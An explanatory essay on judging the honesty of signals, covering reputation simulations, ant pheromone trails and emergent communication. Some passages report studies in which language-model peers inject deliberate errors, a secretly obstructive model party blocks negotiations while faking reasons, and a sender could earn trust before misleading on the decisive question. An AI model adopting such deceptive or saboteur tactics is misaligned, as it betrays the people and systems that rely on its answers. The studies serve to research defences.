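Many reports are never checked. A forager that hears of a snake on the left path and turns right won't learn whether the snake was there. Suppose a receiver has checked five of a sender's 20 reports and found three true. If it counts the other 15 as confirmed because nothing went wrong, it estimates the chance that a report is true at 0.86. If it leaves them out, the estimate is 0.57. Even 0.57 may be too high if the sender can predict which reports the receiver will check and lies in the rest. Checking at random times avoids this problem. A receiver that checks one report in ten has a 65% chance of catching at least one of ten lies. Proofs attached to messages could settle some of the remaining cases.

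The receiver can also ask others about the sender. A third forager might report confirming eight of the sender's calls and refuting two. If the receiver only half trusts this witness, a simple rule is to halve both counts, to four and one, which gives 0.71. But the witness may be the sender's friend, or the sender itself under another name. Two witnesses may also be repeating what they heard from a third, so the receiver would count the same results twice. To discount a witness properly, the receiver also needs some way to judge that witness's honesty.

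### When agents have little but each other's word

In *A Reputation Game Simulation*, Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm (2022) studied agents that depend almost entirely on such testimony. The agents talk in pairs, and only about how honest each agent is. Each agent stores its opinion of every other agent as a count of honest statements and a count of dishonest ones, and uses the beta formula to estimate that agent's honesty from them. An agent speaking honestly reports the counts it holds. To lie, it starts from what it thinks the listener already believes and shifts this up for itself and its friends or down for its enemies. Its friends are the agents that have recently spoken better of it than most.

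No agent ever sees another's true honesty, so a listener has to judge each message by indirect signs:

- a lie gives itself away 10% of the time, which Enßlin and colleagues compare to blushing;
- a speaker that describes itself as much less honest than the listener thought is probably telling the truth;
- a message that would change the listener's opinion far more than recent messages did is suspect;
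- a speaker with a good reputation is more believable.

The listener combines these signs into a probability that the message is honest. It adopts the message's content and credits the speaker with an honest statement in proportion to that probability, and it ignores the content and records a lie in proportion to its doubt. It then compresses the result into two counts for each agent, so it can't store a conclusion such as "one of these two is lying, but I don't know which".

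The main simulations had three agents, with 100 runs for each set-up. One agent was honest 97% of the time and another 80%. The third mostly lied; Enßlin and colleagues give its honesty as 0.27 in the set-up and 0.14 in the results. When all three used ordinary strategies, the most honest agent had an average reputation of about 0.65, lower than the 0.7 of the agent that was honest 80% of the time. Its reputation was often near 0.925, but it also clustered around 0.325. Enßlin and colleagues call this the Cassandra syndrome, after the prophetess in Greek myth whom nobody believed. An agent that nearly always states its own view contradicts its listeners more often, and they take this as a sign of lying. Liars avoid this by staying close to what the listener already believes.

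The dishonest agent had an average reputation of about 0.2 when it lied only some of the time. When it lied in every message, its average rose to 0.4 and it sometimes passed 0.95, because its occasional honest statements had included admissions about itself that damaged its reputation more than further lies did. A full-time liar that also tried to model its listeners' beliefs passed 0.95 nearly five times as often if it flattered the agents with the worst reputations. The Max Planck Institute for Astrophysics' *Manipulative communication in humans and machines* explains that those agents lie often, and many of their lies praise the flatterer. Praising itself to the most trusted agent was riskier, but took the liar past 0.95 ten times as often as lying without flattery or self-praise. In some runs it came to believe in its own honesty, although it had recorded every lie it told.

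Suspicion of surprising messages also fails when the messages are repeated. In another test, a propagandist told three isolated listeners 75 times that it was almost perfectly honest. At first, the listeners that started with a low or middling opinion of it trusted it less. But each listener judged surprise against the median of its last ten messages, and after five rounds the propaganda had raised that median enough that the claim was no longer surprising. The propagandist's reputation then rose, most of all with the listener that was most sceptical at the start, before eventually falling again. When the listeners could talk honestly among themselves, two learned to trust each other and reject the propaganda. The original sceptic lost their trust and believed the propaganda even more than it had when isolated.

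Enßlin and colleagues chose many of these rules for convenience and warn that some effects may be artefacts. In groups of four or five, the manipulative strategies still gave an advantage, but a smaller one. A record is useful to the foragers because they can check a signal by walking to the end of the path, which the simulated agents cannot do. Some agents ignored the content of messages and relied on the speaker's reputation and occasional blushes. They learned slowly but got the general tendencies right. Agreement with what the receiver already believes is therefore a poor substitute for even rare direct evidence, such as a blush.

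### Whether language models use a record

Large language models are neural networks trained on text that can answer questions in writing, and they often receive answers from other models. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can use the past answers of these peers to decide which of them to trust. The model sees five earlier questions with each peer's answers, then a new question with the peers' new answers. Zhou and colleagues define the history as excluding the correct answers, so the model has to work out for itself who was right.

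Zhou and colleagues first used reinforcement learning to train small models to answer correctly alongside two peers, one always right and one always wrong. One of the trained models, Qwen 2.5-3B, scored 86.5% on a set of mathematics problems when it could read the peers' reasoning. The researchers then swapped the peers' roles for the final question only. If Qwen had trusted the peer with the better record, it should now have followed that peer to the wrong answer, but its score fell only to 81.1%. When both peers were wrong, its score fell to 48.7%, and a version that saw the peers' answers without their reasoning scored 5.4%. The model depended heavily on its peers, but it judged them mainly by how convincing their latest answers looked.

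In Zhou and colleagues' remedy, the model first sees only the history and writes a profile of each peer. It then answers the new question using the profiles and the peers' new answers, without the history. In one version, the training also rewards the model for naming the reliable peer. This raised Qwen 2.5-3B's score on the mathematics problems from 73.0% to 81.1% when it saw only answers, and from 86.5% to 100% when it also saw reasoning. One peer was always right, so the model only had to follow that peer to get a perfect score.

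A harder test used four peers, three of which deliberately introduced small errors that led to wrong answers. The table shows scores on difficult science questions for models that saw only the peers' answers. The two larger models had no special training.

| Model | Without the history | With profiles, naming the reliable peer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B | 47.5% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.5% | 97.5% |
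| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.0% | 100% |

This test had only 40 questions, so Gemini 3 Pro's gain was four more correct answers. The strongest models named the reliable peer more than 85% of the time. When the peers were four different models that all tried to answer correctly, the gains were smaller and less consistent. On the same questions, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 92.5% to 85.0%.

Using the record also made the models easier to exploit. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the swap with models that used profiles, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy dropped by more than 40%, which confirms that it was relying on its peers' records. A sender could cause the same loss by answering correctly until the question that mattered. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that peers with good records may later fail or become compromised, and leave the problem to future work.

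### Detecting an adversary without better results

Judging the sender correctly helps the receiver only if it changes what the receiver does. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a negotiation framework called TASMAN. Five parties, all run by the same language model, negotiate over a project with five open issues, such as budget and location, each with four options. The parties take turns proposing a complete deal, and a deal passes if four of the five accept it. One party secretly wants no deal but has to give plausible reasons for its votes. The other four are honest in the sense that they want an agreement, although some bargain hard. Every game has at least one deal that all four could accept, so they can always succeed without the adversary.

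Sarker and colleagues had the same parties play 20 games of up to 15 rounds, and ran each series ten times. Between games, each party keeps only a trust score for each of the others, not a transcript. The parties update these scores after each game in one of three ways. In the beta method, the model counts positive and negative observations, and a program computes the score from those counts with a forgetting factor of 0.9. In the second method, the model scores voting behaviour against a fixed list of criteria, and in the third it chooses its own criteria.

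In the main setting, with two hard bargainers, honest parties gave the adversary their lowest score in 82.5% to 100% of assessments by the fifth game. The beta method was the most dependable across models. It worked mainly by raising trust in honest parties to between 0.75 and 0.80. Trust in the adversary stayed near 0.5 because the models recorded little negative evidence. With the fixed list, Gemini 2.5 Flash often mistook hard bargaining for sabotage. When it voted on a proposal from a party it distrusted, that party was usually an honest hard bargainer.

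The scores alone didn't significantly increase the number of agreements. They helped more when the prompt also told the parties how to use them, but the effect depended on the model. These are the agreement rates in the second setting, which had one hard bargainer:

| Model and method | No trust scores | Scores only | Scores with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, beta method | 45.5% | 35.5% | 68.5% |
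| Grok 4.1 Fast, own criteria | 45.5% | 45.0% | 68.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, beta method | 36.5% | 45.0% | 46.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, own criteria | 36.5% | 48.5% | 52.5% |

Sarker and colleagues also tested whether the guidance worked without accurate scores. When they gave guided parties random scores, or 0.5 for everyone, agreement did not rise significantly above the rate without trust. In another test, they gave guided Grok parties the scores that unguided ones had formed. Agreement in the second setting was then 16.5 to 30.5 points higher than among the unguided parties. The unguided parties had therefore known enough about the adversary but had not acted on it.

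In the main setting, about 90% of the failed games between Gemini parties with trust scores included an honest proposal that every honest party could have accepted. The proposal failed because one hard bargainer and the adversary both rejected it. That bargainer had usually identified the adversary, but it recognised in only 0.8% of cases that the adversary's expected rejection made its own vote decisive. Some parties reasoned that the deal would fail whatever they did, when their acceptance would have passed it.

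TASMAN's scores cover obstruction as well as honesty, so they are not strictly honesty estimates. The study had only one adversary, which was instructed to block agreement in every game. It did not test an adversary that cooperates for several games to earn high scores and then blocks the deal that matters most.

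## Trails and other signals left in the environment

A forager can keep a record only of senders it can recognise, and a scent trail doesn't show who laid it. Many ants nevertheless rely on such trails to find food. This is an example of *stigmergy*, which is coordination through changes that agents make to a shared environment. Pierre-Paul Grassé proposed the idea in 1959 to explain how termites build their nests. *Stigmergic optimal transport* (Krishnan and Mahadevan, 2026) describes the marked environment as a memory that all the agents share.

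### How a pheromone trail works

A *pheromone* is a chemical that an animal releases and that other members of its species respond to. In the simplest case, an ant that has found food leaves pheromone on the ground as it walks home. Other ants that come across the trail tend to follow it, and those that reach the food add their own pheromone on the way back. This strengthens the trail, which then attracts more ants. The pheromone evaporates, so the trail fades unless ants renew it.

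Krishnan and Mahadevan write the change in the trail's strength *φ* at any point as

∂*φ*/∂*t* = *k*₊*ρ* − *k*₋*φ* + *D*∇²*φ*

Here *ρ* is the density of ants at that point, *k*₊ is the rate at which they deposit pheromone and *k*₋ is the rate at which it evaporates. The last term describes how the pheromone spreads sideways. Suppose two ants pass a spot every minute, each leaves one unit, and the trail loses pheromone at a rate of 10% a minute. If we ignore the spreading, the strength levels off at 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20 units, where evaporation removes as much as the ants add. If the ants stop coming, the strength halves about every seven minutes.

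In this model, ants steer by relative differences in strength, so 2 units against 1 has the same effect as 20 against 10. No ant needs to know the whole route. In simulations, the ants straightened a curved trail over repeated trips because returning ants marked small corrections to the path. When a food source runs out, ants stop renewing the trail and it disappears without any ant reporting the change.

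### What a trail lacks

The forager on the ridge called to a particular companion at a particular moment, in a code they both knew. A trail lacks most of these properties, and each missing property rules out a way of judging honesty.

| What a message usually has | What a trail has instead | What the receiver can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Stated content | A place and a strength | Compare the content with what the sender believed |
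| A known author | Marks from many ants, mixed together | Keep a record of the sender |
| A date | A strength that depends on both age and traffic | Tell a false mark from one that was true when laid |
| An addressee | Any animal that passes | Work out what the sender wanted this receiver to do |
| A choice to inform | Marking that may be automatic | Learn anything from the sender's reasons |

Food trails have evolved to mean roughly "food along here". Freas, Buehlmann and Spetch (2026) point out in *Combining social and private information* that a trail doesn't show which of its two directions leads to the food, so an ant that joins it in the middle has to use other information. Ants also deposit more pheromone for better food, but individuals differ widely in how much they deposit for the same food, so a strong mark beside a poor source is not necessarily an exaggeration.

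Because the trail doesn't show when ants marked it, a receiver that measures its strength once also can't tell a busy trail from an abandoned one. In the example above, a strength of 20 units may mean that two ants pass every minute, or that four passed every minute until seven minutes ago and none have come since.

When a signal has no addressee, its receiver can't easily apply the reasoning about motives described earlier, which starts from what the sender expects a particular receiver to do. The signal can also reach receivers that the sender doesn't want. *Hacking the Colony* (Aswale, López and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of yellowjacket wasps, which find male Mediterranean fruit flies by smelling the pheromone the flies release to attract mates.

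A signaller's lack of choice can help the receiver. An ant that marks whenever it carries food doesn't choose whether to inform others, so its mark resembles a cue even though the pheromone evolved as a signal. The receiver can't interpret the mark by considering what the ant hoped to gain, but the ant can't use the mark to lie because it can't control its marking.

### Why a strong trail can be weak evidence

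A receiver that treats each mark as independent evidence can become overconfident. Suppose a mark at a fork points towards food 70% of the time, and five ants have marked the left path. If the ants judged independently, Bayes' rule would raise the receiver's belief that the food is on the left from 0.5 to 0.99. But if the first ant chose the left path and the other four followed and marked it without any evidence of their own, the five marks together provide only as much evidence as the first, and the receiver's belief should be 0.7.

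Marks that ants lay on the way home from food are better evidence, because each one comes from an ant that has reached the food. Ten such marks confirm ten times that there was food at the end of the path. They don't show that this path is better than another, because those ants may never have tried the other one.

An ant following a trail can't subtract the evidence it has already counted, as the agents in the tiger game could. It can't tell the marks of ants that found food from those of ants that only followed, or even recognise its own marks.

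In *Messaging strategies and the emergence of echo chambers in collective decision-making*, Kong, Leonard and Hein (2026) simulate groups of 512 agents that track a state of the world, which is either +1 or −1 and changes from time to time. Each agent combines its own noisy observation with signals from an average of about eight others. In one version agents share their observations, in another they share their estimates, and in a third they see only which of two actions the others choose.

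Giving some weight to others improves accuracy in every version. As the weight increases further, accuracy declines gradually if agents share observations or estimates. If they see only actions, accuracy collapses at a critical weight, and eventually the agents do worse than if they ignored one another. The group then keeps its old answer even when the world changes.

To see why, suppose an agent gives each neighbour's action half the weight of its own observation, and all eight neighbours still act as if the state were −1 after it has changed to +1. The agent changes its action only if its own observation exceeds 0.5 × 8 = 4, but observations in the new state average 1. An agent with only two neighbours needs an observation above 1. In the simulations, the agents with the fewest neighbours did respond first.

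Every agent in this model honestly shows which state it thinks is more likely, so the failure doesn't require deception. Kong and colleagues found the same collapse in a model of ants that choose between trails. A small lead in pheromone on one trail attracts more ants, and their marks increase the lead. In the version with two actions, groups escaped the collapse when agents could respond to their own payoffs by no longer listening to others.

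### What lying with a trail would be

If food pheromone means roughly "food along here", an ant that lays it without having found food, or having any other reason to think there is some, leaves a false mark. Whether the mark is also dishonest depends on what the ant believes, if it believes anything. The functional definition of deception is easier to apply, since it requires only that ants lay such marks because the marks mislead.

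Some species deceive ants in this sense. Aswale and colleagues describe slave-making ants that release a "propaganda pheromone", which another colony's ants treat as an alarm. The victims panic and scatter, and the raiders steal their pupae, which grow up to work for the raiders. Aswale and colleagues also note that a faulty robot could lay the same misleading marks as a hostile one. A receiver that knows only the marks therefore can't tell deception from a malfunction.

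An agent can also keep others from food by not marking it. Experiments with evolved robots show how this can develop, although these robots signalled with lights, which left nothing behind once switched off. *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* describes an experiment by Dario Floreano and colleagues (2007), in which small colonies of robots had to find food in an environment that also contained poison, and couldn't tell the two apart. After many rounds of selection, colonies that could signal with light performed significantly better.

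Sara Mitri, Floreano and Laurent Keller reported a less cooperative case in 2009. Their robots at first gave off light at random, but successful robots gathered around the food, so the light was brightest there and revealed where the food was. Other robots evolved to approach the light. Since the robots were competing for the food, selection then favoured those that gave off less light near it. They never stopped giving off light there completely, because a robot gained less by hiding its light as the light became less informative.

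The light near the food began as a cue. Once others responded to it, the senders changed their behaviour at the responders' expense. A receiver that relies on traces left by competitors can therefore lose that source of information without ever encountering a false trace.

### Stale trails

Many misleading trails were accurate when ants laid them. If ants empty a food source, the trail to it stays until the pheromone evaporates, and ants that follow it in the meantime find nothing. In the earlier example, a trail of 20 units takes about half an hour to fall to one unit.

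A trail can also lead to food that is still there but no longer the best available. *Key Factors for the Emergence of Collective Decision in Invertebrates* reviews experiments in which colonies that had concentrated on a poor source failed to switch when a better one appeared. How fast the trail evaporates affects how easily they can switch. Short-lived trails suit food that soon disappears, and long-lived ones suit food that lasts or returns.

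Evaporation therefore involves the same trade-off as the forgetting factor in a sender's record. Using two signals with different lifetimes can ease it. Freas and colleagues describe a study of the big-headed ant, which lays a long-lasting pheromone while exploring and a shorter-lived one when it finds good food. Mathematical modelling in that study suggests that combining them helps the colony respond quickly to new food and adapt when conditions change.

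### Honest trails that trap their followers

Trails can also harm ants even when no ant has laid a false mark and no food has disappeared. In an *ant mill*, ants follow a trail that has closed into a loop, and each ant reinforces the loop as it walks. According to Aswale and colleagues, the circling often ends in the colony's collapse.

Milder traps appear in double-bridge experiments, in which biologists connect an ant nest to food by two routes. If the routes are equally long, a colony usually commits to one, but different colonies choose different routes. If one route is shorter, the colony usually chooses it. But if the biologists add the shorter route after the colony has committed to the longer one, the ants may keep using the longer one.

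*Emergent stigmergy and pheromone-guided decisions in a foraging collective* (Manoj and Prasath, 2026) reproduces these results with a model in which each ant maximises its expected total reward. An outbound ant loses reward for the effort of moving, gains it at the food and gains a little for being where other ants have marked the route. The ants discount later gains and losses, and the discount rate has the same effect in the equations as evaporation.

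Whether the colony can be trapped depends on which ants mark the trail. If only ants returning from food mark it, routes of equal length always receive equal traffic, and a shorter route always receives more than a longer one. Several species, including *Linepithema humile*, also mark on the way out. When outbound ants in the model mark at more than about 90% of the returning ants' rate, a small difference between routes of equal length grows until one carries up to 80% of the outbound traffic. A 1989 experiment found just over 80%.

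Marking on the way out can also keep a colony on the longer of two routes. In one simulation where the longer route was 1% longer, a colony that started on it stayed there, while a colony with no initial preference chose the shorter one. When the difference was 5%, the ants chose the shorter route. In this version of the model, colonies no longer get stuck once the longer route is more than about 1.5% longer, so a stuck colony travels only slightly farther than it needs to.

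An outbound ant that marks a trail because it expects food ahead isn't lying. But its expectation is based only on earlier marks, and later ants can't tell its mark from that of an ant that has been to the food.

Following trails too strongly is another cause of traps. In Krishnan and Mahadevan's simulations, ants that follow weakly wander off and never establish a trail, while those that follow very strongly reinforce early detours before finding a better path. Manoj and Prasath find that if the reward for being near other ants' marks is too strong, ants gather at the strongest part of the trail instead of continuing to the food. They also estimate that a trail takes about one pheromone lifetime to adjust to a change, so even a colony that avoids these traps acts on somewhat old information.

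### A few deceivers in a large colony

A small number of deceivers can produce most of the marks. Suppose a colony has 1,024 ants, and 32 of them are deceivers that mark constantly. The other 992 mark only when they have found food, and so far ten of them have. If every marking ant leaves one mark of equal weight, a new forager finds 42 marks, of which only ten (24%) are honest, even though 97% of the ants are honest.

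A receiver that estimated honesty from the share of honest ants would therefore set *h* at 0.97, when the correct value for a mark is 0.24. The share of honest marks would reach one half if 32 honest ants had found food, and 90% if 288 had. But the false trails draw honest ants away from the food, so the number that find it may never get that high.

Aswale and colleagues simulated a colony with the same numbers of ants but a different rule for combining marks. Their ants lay one pheromone that leads to food and another that leads home. Each patch of ground keeps only the strongest mark of each kind, so many weak honest marks can't outweigh one strong false mark. An ant looking for food tests 32 random points nearby and heads for the one with the most food pheromone, with some random error.

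The deceivers, which Aswale and colleagues call *detractors*, are otherwise like the honest *cooperators*. Detractors start in the nest facing the food and soon begin to lay food pheromone wherever they go. A cooperator's marks weaken with the time since it found food, and a detractor's with the time since it began marking. In early trials the attack therefore failed after about 10,000 steps, so Aswale and colleagues restored a detractor's marks to full strength whenever it happened to visit the nest.

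This change made false marks strongest around the nest, where honest marks are weakest because the ants that lay them have walked all the way from the food. Detractors also follow and reinforce one another's trails. This creates a ring of strong false marks around the nest, in which cooperators circle without finding food.

With 32 detractors, or 3.13% of the colony, each cooperator collected an average of 0.14 units of food over 50,000 steps, compared with 21.74 without detractors. Only 13.1% of cooperators delivered any food. Most of those found it early, returned to the nest and were then trapped. The detractors didn't interfere with the pheromone that leads home, so ants that found food could still deliver it. When the false marks never evaporated, just four detractors, or 0.39% of the colony, cut the food collected to 5% of normal.

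Aswale and colleagues then gave the cooperators a warning pheromone. It works as follows:

1. Each cooperator has a counter called patience, which falls while it follows food pheromone without finding food.
2. As it searches, the cooperator lays warning pheromone, which becomes stronger as its patience falls. With a maximum patience of 250, the warning rises from about 82 to 1,000, the highest strength that any mark can have.
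3. Cooperators ignore food pheromone wherever the warning is stronger.
4. Patience returns to its maximum when the ant finds food, and recovers gradually where there is no food pheromone to warn about.

The table shows the average food collected per cooperator. The second column compares the false marks with ordinary food pheromone.

| Detractors | Evaporation of false marks | Without warnings | With warnings |
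|---|---|---|---|
| None | no false marks | 21.74 | – |
| 3.13% | normal | 0.14 | over 8 |
| 12.5% | five times as fast | 0.12 | almost 8 |
| 50% | never | 0.02 | 0.35 |

With 3.13% detractors, the best settings raised the share of cooperators that found food to more than 96%, but the harvest was just over 8, still less than 40% of normal. If the ants had too little or too much patience, or recovered it too slowly, the harvest was between 1 and 5, because warnings also covered honest trails. In the most extreme case, the warnings evaporated while the false marks did not, and the cooperators circled the nest again.

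The warning pheromone partly makes up for the missing records. An ant can't find out who laid a false trail, but it can leave a warning where the trail misled it. However, the warnings are also anonymous, so detractors could use the defence against the colony by laying warnings over honest trails. The detractors in these simulations laid only food pheromone.

Real ants may have a similar signal. Freas and colleagues describe an experiment in which Pharaoh's ants avoided paper from a path that had led to no food, as if other ants had marked it "no entry". Later attempts to replicate the result failed, and those studies suggest ants may instead abandon such paths because of their own bad experiences.

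### Ants that learn to ignore a trail

An ant could also defend itself by learning that a trail is unreliable. Wenig, Bach and Czaczkes (2021), in *Hard limits to cognitive flexibility*, tested this with the black garden ant. Each ant made 25 trips into a Y-shaped maze. One arm carried a realistic trail, made with an extract from the ants' own glands, and led to bitter quinine, while the unmarked arm led to sugar solution. The researchers switched the sides between trips so the ants could not find the sugar by remembering which side it was on.

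Many ants learned to test the drop with their antennae before drinking, so a wrong choice did them little harm. For this reason, Wenig and colleagues added an electric shock on the marked arm in a second experiment. After about ten trips, the ants no longer relied on the trail, but even after 25 they chose the sugar no more often than they would have by chance. Most came to prefer one side of the maze, which got them to the food faster than on their first visits.

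A preference for one side might have hidden what the ants had learned, so Wenig and colleagues repeated the test on a straight runway. The ants still didn't learn to avoid the trail. Ants did learn to avoid lemon scent when it replaced the pheromone in the maze. The researchers had chosen only ants that initially walked towards the lemon, so an inborn dislike of the scent doesn't explain the result.

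In the maze, the trail always led the wrong way, so a receiver with an honesty estimate of 0 would have gone the opposite way and reached the sugar every time. The ants behaved like a receiver that can lower its estimate from near 1 to 0.5 but no further. Freas and colleagues suggest that trails usually lead to something good, so ants may not have evolved the ability to treat them as a bad sign.

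An ant that ignored all trails would be protected from detractors but would lose the benefit of honest trails. Relying on memory is a more selective defence. In a field experiment that Freas and colleagues describe, researchers placed a Y-shaped maze on the route of giant tropical ants, then moved the pheromone-marked paper to the wrong arm. Most inexperienced ants followed the pheromone, while most experienced ants went where they had found food before.

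Ants also adjust how much they rely on memory. More of them follow the trail when dim light makes landmarks harder to see, or when a drop of sugar on the trail indicates better food than they remember. An experienced ant can thus compare a trail with what it already knows, but an ant on its first trip has no memory of the route or the food to compare it with.

### Digital pheromones

Engineers have copied trails in software, where a *digital pheromone* is a number stored for each place on a shared map. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Aina and Ha, 2025) uses such a map for simulated robots that carry pellets through a narrow tunnel. Whenever a robot moves, the software records that the place is occupied, whether the robot is carrying a pellet and what it is doing. The occupancy value decays over time. Nearby robots receive these values as part of their observations,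 and each robot learns how to respond through reinforcement learning.

With eight robots, the system made 110 successful trips in a test, compared with 35 for the best of six methods without the map. The map explains only part of the improvement. It helped teams of three or four, but five robots still got stuck in the tunnel until Aina and Ha also trained them one at a time.

These robots don't separately estimate whether a mark is honest. They learn whatever response to the marks earns the most reward. Because every mark in training is accurate, they never have a reason to learn to doubt one. Aina and Ha assume that the robots sense the marks accurately and are all of the same kind. This is reasonable for their system, because the software writes the marks and the robots can't choose what to record. A robot with different aims could still mislead the others through its movements, for example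 by waiting in the tunnel to make it look busy.

Pitteri, Guizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Ant swarm functional control via stigmergic Reinforcement Learning agents*, show how much control an agent can gain through marks alone. They added 30 learning agents to 300 simulated ants that follow fixed rules. The agents could influence the ants only by laying pheromone, and their rewards depended on whether the ants gathered along thin trails, wherever those led. The ants responded to pheromone in the same way whoever had laid it.

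Pitteri and colleagues scored the trails on a scale where values closer to 0 are better and clear trails score above about −1.6. The average was −5.99 without the added agents and −1.43 with them. The agents laid more pheromone than the ants did, which explains part of the difference, but they had also learned where to lay it. When 30 additional ants laid as much pheromone as the agents but moved by the ordinary rules, the average was −3.63, and the ants formed dense clusters instead of trails.

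One of the ten trained policies produced no trails, two failed occasionally, and ants with a poor sense of smell were harder to steer. But the ants had no defence against the policies that worked, because they couldn't recognise the agents or check where a trail led. Designers of digital systems could give receivers more information than a chemical trail does by using a map that also stores who wrote each mark and when. A receiver could then discount old marks and keep a record for each author, provided that agents can't forge these details.

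## Telling truthful from misleading signals while agents learn

Even a complete record of a sender's signals shows only how they relate to the world. The receiver can't tell from it whether the signals are honest unless the two agents share a settled code. The problem is worse when both agents are still learning, because the code can change while the receiver is working it out.

### The reversed-code problem

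Suppose one forager on the ridge uses code A, in which a high call means "left", and always lies. Another uses code B, in which a high call means "right", and never lies.

| What the sender sees | Liar with code A | Honest sender with code B |
|---|---|---|
| Food on the left | low call, meaning "right" | low call, meaning "left" |
| Food on the right | high call, meaning "left" | high call, meaning "right" |

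The two senders make the same call whatever they see. Mistakes don't separate them either. If both see the correct side 90% of the time, each gives a low call in 90% of the cases where the food is on the left. A receiver that applies Bayes' rule to the two possibilities gets

P(liar | calls) ÷ P(honest | calls) = [P(calls | liar) ÷ P(calls | honest)] × [P(liar) ÷ P(honest)]

The expression in the first brackets equals 1 for every series of calls, even if the receiver later finds out where the food was each time. A receiver that starts by assigning a 30% probability to facing the liar will still assign 30% after a thousand calls.

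The receiver can nevertheless learn to find the food, because a low call goes with food on the left in both cases. In *Signals* (2010), Skyrms argues that a signal's meaning is nothing more than this kind of correlation. As *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) presents his argument, if the conditions in which senders use a signal entirely determine its meaning, then signals are in a sense inherently honest. On that view, a forager that always lies in code A is just using code B.

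The liar gives a low call expecting to send its companion right, while the honest sender expects the same call to send its companion left. Once the companion learns to go left after a low call, the honest sender has what it wanted, but the liar has a reason to change its calls. A companion that has learned to use the calls therefore still needs to know which sender it faces.

### Evidence that separates the two senders

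A fixed public code lets an observer identify a lie. If a designer gave both foragers code A and the sender knows this, a sender that clearly saw food on the left but gave a low call was lying. If the sender is a stranger, the receiver can test which code it uses by exchanging roles. The receiver gives a high call for food on the left and watches where the stranger goes. If the stranger trusts the call, it will go left under code A and right under code B.

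Knowing the sender's payoff also helps, because it changes the receiver's prior odds that the sender is honest. Suppose nine foragers in ten use code A, and the receiver has heard a long run of reversed calls. If the foragers share their food, the receiver might expect only 1% of them to lie constantly and the rest to be honest. A liar with code A has a weight of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and an honest sender with code B has 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099, so the sender is honest with probability 0.92. If the foragers compete and half of them would lie constantly, the weights are 0.45 and 0.05, and the same calls imply a probability of only 0.10.

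The receiver can also change what the sender sees. Moving the food while the sender watches shows which call goes with which side and whether the calls depend on the food at all. But it doesn't distinguish a liar from an honest sender, because both respond to the food in the same way. To tell them apart, the receiver has to show the sender that the gain from lying has changed, for instance by offering to share whatever it finds.

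| What the sender sees | Liar with code A | Honest sender with code B |
|---|---|---|
| Food on the left, and it eats what its companion misses | low call | low call |
| Food on the left, and they share what its companion finds | high call | low call |

This test works only if the sender believes the offer and expects its companion to interpret calls as before. A liar that recognises the test can keep giving reversed calls and pass as a user of code B.

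A sender that learns by adding balls to urns has no expectations to test. A designer who logs the rewards during training can still tell an honest sender from a liar, though the receiver usually can't. The honest sender's urns gained balls when the receiver found the food, and the liar's gained them when the receiver missed it.

### Signals whose meaning keeps changing

Many artificial agents start without a signalling code and, like the foragers with their urns, develop one as they learn from rewards. *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication* (2024) calls the study of such agents *emergent communication*. The agents may develop a precise language, a vague one, or none at all, as *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (2016) points out.

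Suppose two competing foragers start with code A and keep learning. The ridge forager eats whatever its companion misses, and at first its calls are true 90% of the time.

| Stage | Calls that are true under code A | What the receiver does | How often it finds the food |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signal is informative | 90% | follows code A | 90% |
| The sender exploits it | 20% | follows code A | 20% |
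| The receiver ignores it | 20% | picks a path at random | 50% |
| The signal changes meaning | 20% | does the opposite | 80% |

In the last stage, the receiver now reverses the sender's calls, so the sender gains by making them true under code A again. The cycle can then repeat with the two codes swapped. The robots described earlier, which evolved to give off less light near food, went through something like the first half of this cycle.

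An honesty estimate lags behind these changes. Suppose the receiver has counted 90 true calls and 10 false ones when the sender switches to telling the truth only 20% of the time. With the beta formula, the estimate takes about 133 more calls, about 107 of them false, to fall below one half. By then the sender may have changed again. A forgetting factor shortens this delay but does not eliminate it.

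Learning also limits deception, because receivers stop responding to signals that usually mislead them. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* describes this as a kind of immunity to sustained, large-scale deception. It adds that deception can still persist if meanings keep shifting and the signal stays useful enough for receivers to go on responding.

Experiments with neural networks suggest that a conflict of interest often prevents agents from developing a code at all. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018), selfish agents failed to negotiate when they had only arbitrary symbols, but succeeded when messages had a built-in meaning. Agents that also valued each other's rewards succeeded with the arbitrary symbols. *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) found that agents with partly competing interests did learn to communicate, in proportion to how much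 they cooperated.

Even a stable pair of agents may not have a code that an outsider can write down. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey of the field, warns that agents may not use a symbol consistently across contexts and turns. So an observer who sees a symbol used in an unexpected situation can't assume that the sender is lying.

### Measuring whether agents communicate

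In 2019, the usual evidence that agents had learned to communicate was that they earned more reward with a communication channel than without one. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, argued for finer measures of two kinds. Measures of *positive signalling* test whether an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, while measures of *positive listening* test whether a message changes what its receiver does.

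A common measure of positive signalling is *speaker consistency*, the mutual information between an agent's message *m* and its own next action *a*:

SC = Σ P(*a*, *m*) × log [P(*a*, *m*) ÷ (P(*a*) P(*m*))]

The measure is zero if the message reveals nothing about the action. *Emergent Language* (2024), a more recent survey, still lists it, but uses the agent's whole history of states and actions instead of the next action.

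Lowe and colleagues tested the measure with pairs of agents that exchanged messages and then acted at the same time. Each agent's payoff depended on both agents' actions but not on the messages themselves, and the agents' interests only partly overlapped. When the payoffs were the same in every round, the agents didn't learn to communicate. When the payoffs changed at random each round, their messages began to predict their actions. As a check, the researchers trained other agents while replacing each message with a random one before the receiver saw it. The table shows speaker consistency for games with two, four and eight actions per agent.

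| Training | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Receivers see random messages | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

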